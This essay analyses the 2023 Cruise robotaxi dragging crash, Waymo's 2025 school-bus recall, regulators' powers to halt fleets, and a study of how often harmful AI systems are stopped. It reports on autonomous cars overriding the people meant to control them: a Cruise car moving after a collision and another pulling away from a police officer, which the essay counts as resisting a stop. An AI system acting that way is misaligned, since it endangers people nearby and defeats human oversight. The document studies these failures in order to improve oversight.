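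Exponent concluded that a human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit her too. Koopman, however, criticizes the robotaxi for speeding up from 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crossing. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

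The dragging was a separate harm from the impact, and it remained preventable for longer. Braking could not have prevented the impact once the pedestrian had been in the lane for more than an instant. Almost two seconds after the impact, the dragging was still entirely preventable. The car only had to stay where it was, which required no fast reaction. Koopman writes that pulling over undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said more cautiously that pulling over may have caused further injury.

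### How the software chose to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or moved it out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

1. It detected that something had touched the outside of the car.
2. It sorted the object into one of two groups. One contained motor vehicles and other large objects. The other contained everything else, and the software treated everything in it as a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
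3. It used the object's last tracked position to decide whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides.
4. It estimated the severity and picked a response. A frontal impact with this pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed still. A side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for a place at the edge of the road.
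5. Before an outermost lane stop, it checked on its map whether the car was already in an acceptable place.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, Cruise's software recognised her only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The missing label did not affect the choice between stopping and pulling over, because the software treated an unidentified object like a pedestrian anyway. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, changing labels had undermined the software's prediction of where Herzberg was going.

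The collision software relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Just before the impact, the woman was so low and so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, so the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

There may have been a sensible reason for the distinction. Someone who walks into the side of a slow car usually falls beside it, so the car can often move forward without touching them again, whereas someone hit by the front may end up underneath. But this reasoning depends on the car correctly measuring where the impact was, and a person lying close to the bumper is among the hardest things for its sensors to locate.

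The movement also depended on a second error, in the car's map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane between it and the kerb, so an outermost lane stop should have left it where it was. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software determined that the car still had to find a place to stop. Cruise publicly described the map error as "not a leading cause" of the movement. That seems a little generous, since a correct map would probably have kept the car still. The description is reasonable in another sense, because if the crash had happened one lane further from the kerb, the misjudged impact would have set the car moving even with a perfect map.

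Koopman concludes that maps will always contain some errors, so a wrongly drawn lane edge should never be enough to make a car drive over somebody.

### A spinning wheel ended the movement

The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its anti-lock brakes had responded when the front wheel ran over the woman. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them, and it could not combine these signals to infer that a person was under the car.

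The car stopped for an unrelated reason, a suspected hardware fault. As it pulled forward, the woman's body resisted it and one wheel began to spin. Software that checks for hardware faults found that the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, summarises this as a suspected failure of a wheel speed sensor. The software then put the car in a *degraded state*, a mode for a vehicle that may no longer drive properly, and stopped it.

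Exponent calls the second stop immediate, but it took three seconds. In the first stop, the car slowed at an average of 0.44 g, a rate that could have stopped it from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds. Koopman points out that the timing fits a mode in Cruise's documents in which the car slows gradually. Slowing gradually is suitable when a sensor may be faulty, but not when a person is trapped.

It was also lucky that the fault appeared at all. Without it, the woman might have been under the moving car for five times the distance, because Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a whole block while searching for a place to pull over. Cruise also had a milder category of degraded state, in which the correct response was to pull over. If the software had put the odd wheel speeds in that category, the fault would have been another trigger for the car to keep moving.

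Remote staff could not have stopped the car sooner than its fault detection did. If they connected five seconds after the impact, they had 0.8 seconds before the car began to stop by itself, which is less than most people need to react. Luu reproduces a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer said the car had already moved one or two lengths before they connected. One remote operator recalled instead that the car was "already pulling over". On either account, nobody could have refused the movement before it began.

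### Clearing the road or staying put

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that public pressure may have shaped the design. In the months before the crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at incidents. However, the only reason given in the published analysis is the wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

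There are still strong reasons for a car to pull over after a crash. A driver coming up behind a stopped car may not notice it in time, especially in the dark, and a second crash can injure the robotaxi's passengers, the other driver and anyone lying on the road. Someone approaching at 40 km/h, the speed limit on that street, needs about 25 metres to stop, assuming the delay and braking rate used earlier for a human driver. At motorway speeds the distance is several times as long. A car stopped in a lane can also delay an ambulance coming for the person it hit.

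Most collisions also don't leave anyone under the car. If a passing van knocks off a robotaxi's wing mirror, there is little reason to keep the car stopped in traffic until someone working remotely has checked the damage.

The case for staying still is that the car can't check for itself what has happened. A human driver who has felt a bump gets out and looks, and Exponent says an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. A driverless car has nobody on board to do this. Its sensors point mostly outwards, and its record of the seconds before the impact is least reliable when somebody has fallen close to the bumper. Keeping the car still was the right response for many minutes, not just the first two seconds. After it had stopped for good, firefighters told the remote staff several times to disable it and make sure it didn't move, and they used heavy rescue tools to free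 the woman.

The risk of a second crash was also fairly small at that moment, because it was an urban street with a low speed limit and the Nissan had only just stopped in the next lane. The robotaxi left a known, stationary position for a slightly better one at the kerb, which it had in effect already reached.

### When a minimal risk condition adds risk

The definition of a minimal risk condition covers the car's final state, stopped and stable, but sets no limit on the harm the car may do while reaching it. In San Francisco the car had already stopped, and all the harm from the dragging came when it moved again to reach a better stopping place.

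Which position carries less risk depends on who is nearby, and after a collision the car often has poor information about that. Koopman therefore proposes that the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. Cruise's software fell far short of this, since it treated the collision as one with a vulnerable road user but had not located that person.

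He also recommends a short wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if it annoys other drivers. The wait would have been easy to arrange in this crash, because the car had requested help and staff connected about three seconds after it first stopped. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Ten or fifteen seconds would probably have been enough for that operator to tell the car to stay where it was.

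However, a remote agent sees the scene through the car's own cameras, most of which don't show the space under the car, so an agent who sees nobody may wrongly conclude that nobody is there. Cruise's handling of information that night is another reason to doubt remote checks. Although remote staff had seen the impact, the incident team classified the crash as a minor collision 20 minutes afterwards and as a major one only about two hours after the crash. An agent's approval is of little use unless someone has asked the agent directly whether a person could be under the car.

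Koopman's other remedy is an employee in the car. He argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that one of them could have prevented the dragging. Responding to a loud bump is much easier than watching for a hazard that almost never comes. Uber's operator in the Tempe crash was not watching the road, but still braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The Cruise car took over a second longer than that to begin pulling over after its own impact. Employing someone to sit in the car is an expensive way to check one rare decision, but it would probably have worked in this case.

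### Recall 23E-086

Cruise submitted a recall report on 2 November 2023, which NHTSA registered as recall 23E-086, dated 7 November. By then, California had suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not clearly told officials about the dragging.

The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software, and Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise said the collision software could make a car try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

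Cruise updated its collision software and said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It installed the update on its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to the road. The claim is plausible, but handling this crash is not a very demanding standard, because the engineers already knew about it when they wrote the update. Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

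The recall report doesn't mention a human check. The update was meant to make the software better at deciding when to pull over, but the software still made the decision. Having the car wait for a remote agent, as Koopman suggests, would also offer some protection against mistakes engineers haven't yet discovered, such as moving when a cyclist's clothing has caught on the rear of the car.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. It reached this estimate after three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations. The range can be compared with the company's actual record, since the October crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in just over five million miles. If such events occur at random at an average rate of one in *M* miles, the probability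 of at least one in *m* miles is

P = 1 − e^(−m/M)

Over five million miles, this gives a 39% chance of at least one such crash if the rate is one in 10 million miles, and 5% if it is one in 100 million. The crash was therefore not very surprising at the pessimistic end of Cruise's range and unlikely at the optimistic end, but a single crash can't establish the true rate.

Even such a low rate matters for a fleet, because its cars together cover many miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise would have had to expect another such collision somewhere within that range of time, and sooner with the larger fleet it was planning.

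### A different sequence in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and, unlike the Cruise car, stayed in its lane after the collision (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

The girl had got out of a car in a queue outside the school. She ran or walked quickly into the road between that car and a large Chevrolet in front of it, away from any crossing. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

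The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. In San Francisco, a bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services.

The Waymo sequence is clearly better, because the car stopped and didn't move again until a person had looked and called for help. But the Waymo crash was a much easier test. It happened in daylight, and the girl was not under the car and walked away, so an agent could have confirmed where she was with one look at the pavement. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the car stayed in its lane, which may have been due to a fixed rule or to the collision being correctly classified. It is too early to conclude that a Waymo car would have stayed still in the San Francisco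 crash.

The account also does not include how long the car stood in the lane or what the agent checked before moving it. The NTSB published the account as preliminary information in March 2026, and its investigation is open. NHTSA started its own evaluation five days after the crash.

### Which movements need a human check, and how long can the car wait?

After both crashes, designers have to decide which movements following a collision require a person's approval, and how long a car may stand in the road while it waits for that approval.

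A rough calculation helps with the waiting time. Suppose that *p* is the probability that moving the car would injure somebody under or against it, and that a remote agent would recognise the danger in a share *d* of such cases. Suppose also that a stationary car causes a second crash at an average rate of *r* per second, and that the two kinds of injury are equally bad. Waiting *T* seconds for the agent prevents more harm than it causes if

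T < p × d / r

The following invented values illustrate how much the result depends on the road and on what the car has hit. The agent recognises 80% of the dangers in every row.

| Situation | Chance that moving injures someone | Second crash, on average | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, minor contact | 1% | Once in 10 hours of standing | 4.8 minutes |
| Dark motorway, minor contact | 1% | Once in 10 minutes of standing | 4.8 seconds |
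| Dark motorway, the car hit a person and lost track of them | 20% | Once in 10 minutes of standing | 1.6 minutes |

After a minor contact on a dark motorway, an agent may well be too slow, and the car should probably get itself to the hard shoulder. On a city street, there is time for a careful look and even a second opinion. If the car has hit somebody and doesn't know where they are, waiting for an agent is worthwhile even on the motorway, provided one answers within a minute or so. The formula treats injuries as interchangeable and leaves out the robotaxi's passengers, who may be in danger in a stationary car, so it can't set an actual limit. Engineers would need real crash rates to set one.

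Choosing which movements should require a human check seems easier. A sensible rule would require one before any movement after a collision with something that is not clearly a vehicle. Cruise's software already made this distinction, and it had correctly classed the unidentified object as not clearly a vehicle. Under such a rule, the car in San Francisco would have stayed still despite the wrong impact location and the faulty map.

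The rule would also keep a car stopped after it hit a cardboard box, and some of these stops would block traffic needlessly. But they would be far less frequent than the questions about dark traffic lights that overwhelmed Waymo's agents in December 2025, and collisions rarely happen to hundreds of cars at once. The rule would need an exception for a car in immediate danger, such as one on a railway crossing. If no agent answers on an ordinary city street, the car should stay where it is with its hazard lights on, because the first person who can look underneath it may be a passer-by.

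## Recalls, suspended permits and halted fleets: what withdrawal can and cannot undo

Withdrawing software or a permit after an incident can at best prevent a repetition, and it may fail to do even that. Cruise's recall of its collision software in November 2023 could protect other pedestrians, but it could not help the woman one of its cars had already dragged. In November 2025 Waymo replaced the software on about 3,000 robotaxis within two weeks because some had driven past stopped school buses, but some of its cars kept doing so afterwards.

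### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other "priority vehicles". The company told NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release of 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

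| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release on most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First case that Waymo later traces to the fault; on the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to install a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
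| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

The Atlanta car came from a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near pupils who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

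Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first known case. It spent most of that time noticing the pattern, finding the cause and writing new software, and the installation itself took 12 days. Waymo filed the recall 23 days after finishing the installation, so the recall was largely a formal record of a completed repair. The recall still matters legally because NHTSA can examine whether the remedy was adequate.

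### How many violations followed the fix?

All 19 violations in Austin happened before Waymo finished rolling out the update on 17 November 2025. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them from 19 August to 14 November. Reports often mention them alongside the claim that the update failed, which makes it sound as if they all came afterwards.

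The confusion probably comes from a letter of 5 November, in which Waymo told the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that it had counted five violations since that letter (Austin ISD, 2025). But Waymo had only started installing the fix on 5 November, so the five cars may not have had it yet. Their software versions would show whether they did.

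Stronger evidence against the fix came later. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least five of them therefore happened after the rollout was complete.

Waymo linked only 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault. Even if all 12 were from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations must have had another cause, or one Waymo had not identified. NewsNation reports that the district's records of violations begin in the first week of school in August, before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Going back to the July software would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

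The number of vehicles also varies between documents, and none of the figures is a count of cars that passed a bus. NHTSA estimated 2,000 in October 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 in December, and the November 2026 query covers 2,895. The recall counted every car that could drive without a human and had run the affected software, and NHTSA still used 3,067 in January 2026. The November figure is 172 lower. Waymo may have retired that many cars by then, but the reports on the query do not explain the difference.

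NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. These statements can both be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter, or if some never led to a citation. NHTSA will use its query to assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, Claims Journal reports. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy failed.

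### Why a quick update can fail

A company can update thousands of robotaxis in days because they all run copies of the same software. But the update corrects only the causes its engineers have found, and the videos from Austin suggest there were several.

NewsNation describes some cars that stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, others that passed the first stop arm and braked abruptly beside the bus before reaching the second, and some that did not stop at all. The fault in Waymo's recall report applies to cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again. It would not explain a car that never slowed down, whose software may have failed to recognise the flashing lights. Waymo's release also contained other improvements for school buses, which its public report does not describe.

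The violation on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause, a remote agent's wrong answer to a query from the car. Changing how the car responds to priority vehicles could not have corrected that answer.

Testing may miss such causes. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. According to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed. The test could help Waymo learn how various lights look to its sensors, but a car park lacks the other drivers who were streaming past the bus on 12 January.

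A new release can also create faults, as the one in August did. Waymo therefore installed the fix in stages, which limits the damage if a fix is faulty. But the last cars updated keep the old fault for longer, in this case up to 12 days.

### What would show that the fix worked

In its December 2025 information request, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of violations means little without this figure, which would let the regulator calculate how often the cars fail and compare the rate before and after the update.

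Suppose that cars with the new software meet *n* stopped buses and pass none of them illegally. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo could collect these in six school weeks if 100 cars each met one stopped bus per school day. It could put safety drivers in those cars to prevent violations and record each one they prevented.

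Austin's early figures were too small to show much either way. Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. The eight weeks afterwards included roughly three weeks of school holidays, so an unchanged fleet would have produced about eight violations in the remaining time. The district counted five. If violations occur at random with an average of eight, the chance of five or fewer is

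P = Σ e⁻⁸ 8ᵏ/k! ≈ 19%, summed from k = 0 to 5

Even if the update had no effect, there was therefore about a one in five chance of results this good. Waymo still spoke of "material improvement" around that time, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The company may have had better data, but the public figures did not establish an improvement.

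The absence of citations since March 2026 is stronger evidence. At one violation per school week, Austin alone would have had around 20 by early November. Something has probably improved, unless the cars now meet fewer buses or the cameras catch fewer violations. But citations don't capture every violation. Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring, and it never led to a ticket.

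The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA stated that most of them came after it, because the period afterwards was much longer. If ten incidents happened in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. Even if violations became less frequent, the remedy may have been inadequate, because the cars were supposed to stay stopped every time.

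Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. Between August and the time of NewsNation's report, the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations, only 19 of them to Waymo. But about 98% of ticketed drivers do not get a second ticket, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo's fleet can be counted as hundreds of drivers with very few tickets each or as one driver with 19. Counting it as one driver is better for judging a software fix, because a failure by one car is evidence about every car with the same software.

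### Standing down before a fix is proved

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. It wanted the pause to last until Waymo had made deeper changes to its software and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. One video showed a car driving on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

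The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" because it disagreed with the district's risk assessment (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working*). When Waymo announced its recall, it again declined to suspend service and said that its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine violations since May 2025, urged their bus drivers to take extra care (Education Week, 2026).

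The main argument for pausing is that an unnecessary pause would lose Waymo some fares and make passengers travel another way, while driving with a bad fix could kill a child. School buses also run at predictable times, so Waymo could time a pause to match the danger fairly well. The wrong answer on 12 January came at 7:55 a.m., within the hours when the district had wanted Waymo off the road.

Waymo also has a reasonable argument. No collision had occurred, and the cars could still detect and brake for children while passing a bus. The company says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If its passengers switched to human drivers, some of the danger would shift to those cars. A pause of more than eight hours a day would affect the whole city, including streets without a school bus.

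A low crash rate across all driving does not show that the cars are safer than humans around stopped school buses, or that a pause would merely replace one risk with another. But the district's demand for a guarantee was too strict, since no company can promise that a car will never break a traffic law.

A temporary pause in November still seems justified. The fault endangered children. Waymo had validated its fix before installing it, but the whole fleet had run it for only three days when the district asked for the pause. A few weeks with safety drivers at school hours would have given much better evidence of whether the fix worked. Waymo could also have tried a narrower measure, such as keeping its cars away from bus stops while pupils were getting on and off.

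The district couldn't impose any of this. It could send tickets of $300 each, or $5,700 for 19 violations. Texas law has prevented cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. NHTSA did not order a pause either. Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

### California withdraws permission from Cruise

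A recall addresses an identified fault, but an authority that suspends a permit can take cars off the road without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did this to Cruise on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash in San Francisco.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service, effective immediately. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe for operation by the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver.

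The second ground concerned a meeting on 3 October, the day after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that ended with the car's first stop, and did not tell them that the car then moved again with the pedestrian underneath. The DMV said it learned this from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Later, the law firm Cruise hired concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, probably over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging.

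A regulator that doubts a company's account has good reason to halt the company's cars even before it understands the technical fault. Regulators usually depend on the company for the video, the logs and the explanation, and if the company withholds the most important part, they can't judge whether a proposed fix is enough.

The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In 2024 the company returned to some cities with people at the wheel, but it never resumed its driverless service. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report.

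General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024 and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. The permit suspension clearly damaged Cruise, but it was probably not the only reason for the closure. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. By then General Motors had invested billions of dollars in Cruise, which had no driverless revenue.

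### Who can halt a fleet

The power to stop a fleet depends heavily on where the cars are.

| Authority | Main powers | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's DMV | Suspend or revoke permits for testing and public use | Covers only California |
| California's Public Utilities Commission | Suspend permission to carry passengers | Does not by itself ban driving without passengers |
| NHTSA | Investigate, order a recall, seek penalties or a court order | Issues no general operating permit that it could suspend |
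| Britain's transport secretary | Suspend or withdraw authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The full scheme is not yet in force |

The DMV's suspension of Cruise took all of the company's driverless cars off California's roads at once. In 2025 the DMV proposed giving itself narrower options, such as limiting the size of a fleet or the area where it drives. Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have also been able to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

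At the federal level, companies certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and NHTSA acts mainly when it finds a defect. It can order a recall, but must first give the manufacturer a chance to respond. Most companies recall their vehicles voluntarily before that point, as Waymo did. Companies can also face large penalties for not answering NHTSA's questions. Waymo risked up to $27,874 a day, and about $139 million in total, if it failed to answer questions about school buses.

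Aviation regulators can act faster. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, according to *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how authorities halt dangerous systems (Perez, 2026). NHTSA has no equally direct way to ground a robotaxi fleet.

Britain chose a system closer to licensing. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a company becomes responsible for how it drives. The secretary can later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies that run vehicles without a responsible person on board will also need an operator's licence. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which addresses disputes like the one over Cruise's video. The government plans to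 bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers on a large fleet.

### When a whole fleet stops in the road

An order to halt a fleet reaches cars that are already in traffic, many with passengers inside. If the cars simply stop, they can be stranded on the road, as at least 100 robotaxis were in Wuhan after a malfunction at the end of March 2026. The technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service called Apollo Go in the Chinese city.

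Nobody had ordered the cars to stop. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. Passengers were left in stationary cars, some on busy roads, and other drivers had to get around them. The police explanation does not identify the part that failed. If the cars lost a central service they all needed, engineers could make them less dependent on it, but a better connection would not help if every car had the same software fault.

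The stoppage in Wuhan resembled the one during San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions for answers from remote staff. The trouble in San Francisco started outside the company, whereas police traced Wuhan's to the robotaxi system itself. A faulty update or a badly designed halt order could leave cars stopped in the same way.

Clearing stopped cars from the road takes much longer than stopping them. Suppose 100 cars cannot move by themselves and the company has 20 recovery crews. If each crew needs 15 minutes per car, including the drive there, the last car leaves the road after 75 minutes, or later if the stopped cars have jammed the streets the crews must use.

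An authority that halts a fleet should specify where the cars must go. For a fault like Waymo's, where cars illegally passed stopped school buses, the company could refuse new trips, finish the current ones and send the empty cars to their depots. This might take an hour, during which some cars could still pass a school bus, but it would not leave hundreds of cars blocking traffic. An immediate stop makes sense if the cars have become dangerous everywhere, for example because an update has impaired their braking. Even then, cars that can still steer safely should leave railway crossings and fast lanes before stopping.

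### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to measure how often people halt an AI system that is causing harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. After setting aside 80 cases to develop his method, he examined 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. About 80% of the remaining 1,213 incidents (972) involved no stop.

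Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification. Neither saw the other's answers, and both followed instructions that Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. They agreed in about 80% of the retained cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez settled their disagreements with a set of rules and decided the contested cases involving physical harm himself.

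Both models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 deliberately difficult cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. The sample is too small and unusual to give an error rate for the whole study.

The definition of a stop is also harder to apply than one would expect from the 80% figure. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after it has finished causing harm does not count as a stop. He therefore recorded no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a shopping centre in 2016, although the centre took its robots out of service within days. But he counted Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash, when Herzberg was already dead. Both decisions protected other people in the same way, so it is difficult to see why only Uber's should count.

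In the 241 cases with a stop, people usually acted through a company, agency or court. Only 32 stops (13%) came from a technical cutoff inside the system, perhaps because a successful automatic stop often prevents the harm, so nobody reports the incident. For the same reason, the 80% figure does not measure the share of all dangerous AI behaviour that goes unstopped.

Perez found that somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system in 340 of the cases without a stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but a necessary legal power or technology did not exist.

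| Type of harm | Legal or institutional power missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 cases | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |

For most harms, such as false information or unfair decisions, the technology to stop the system usually existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use. For physical harm, the missing element was technical in about 80% of cases. This fits the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, where only the car or somebody inside it, not a regulator, could have intervened in the few seconds that mattered.

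The physical group is small, however, and less relevant to robots than it first appears. Of its 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots, mostly about self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. Perez had not planned this comparison in advance, and he has no figure for how well the two models agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical.

His category of systems that resist being stopped also needs careful interpretation. It contains only two incidents, and one is a Cruise car that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to stop. If so, the car moved because its software ranked a better parking position above staying where the officer wanted it, not to escape.
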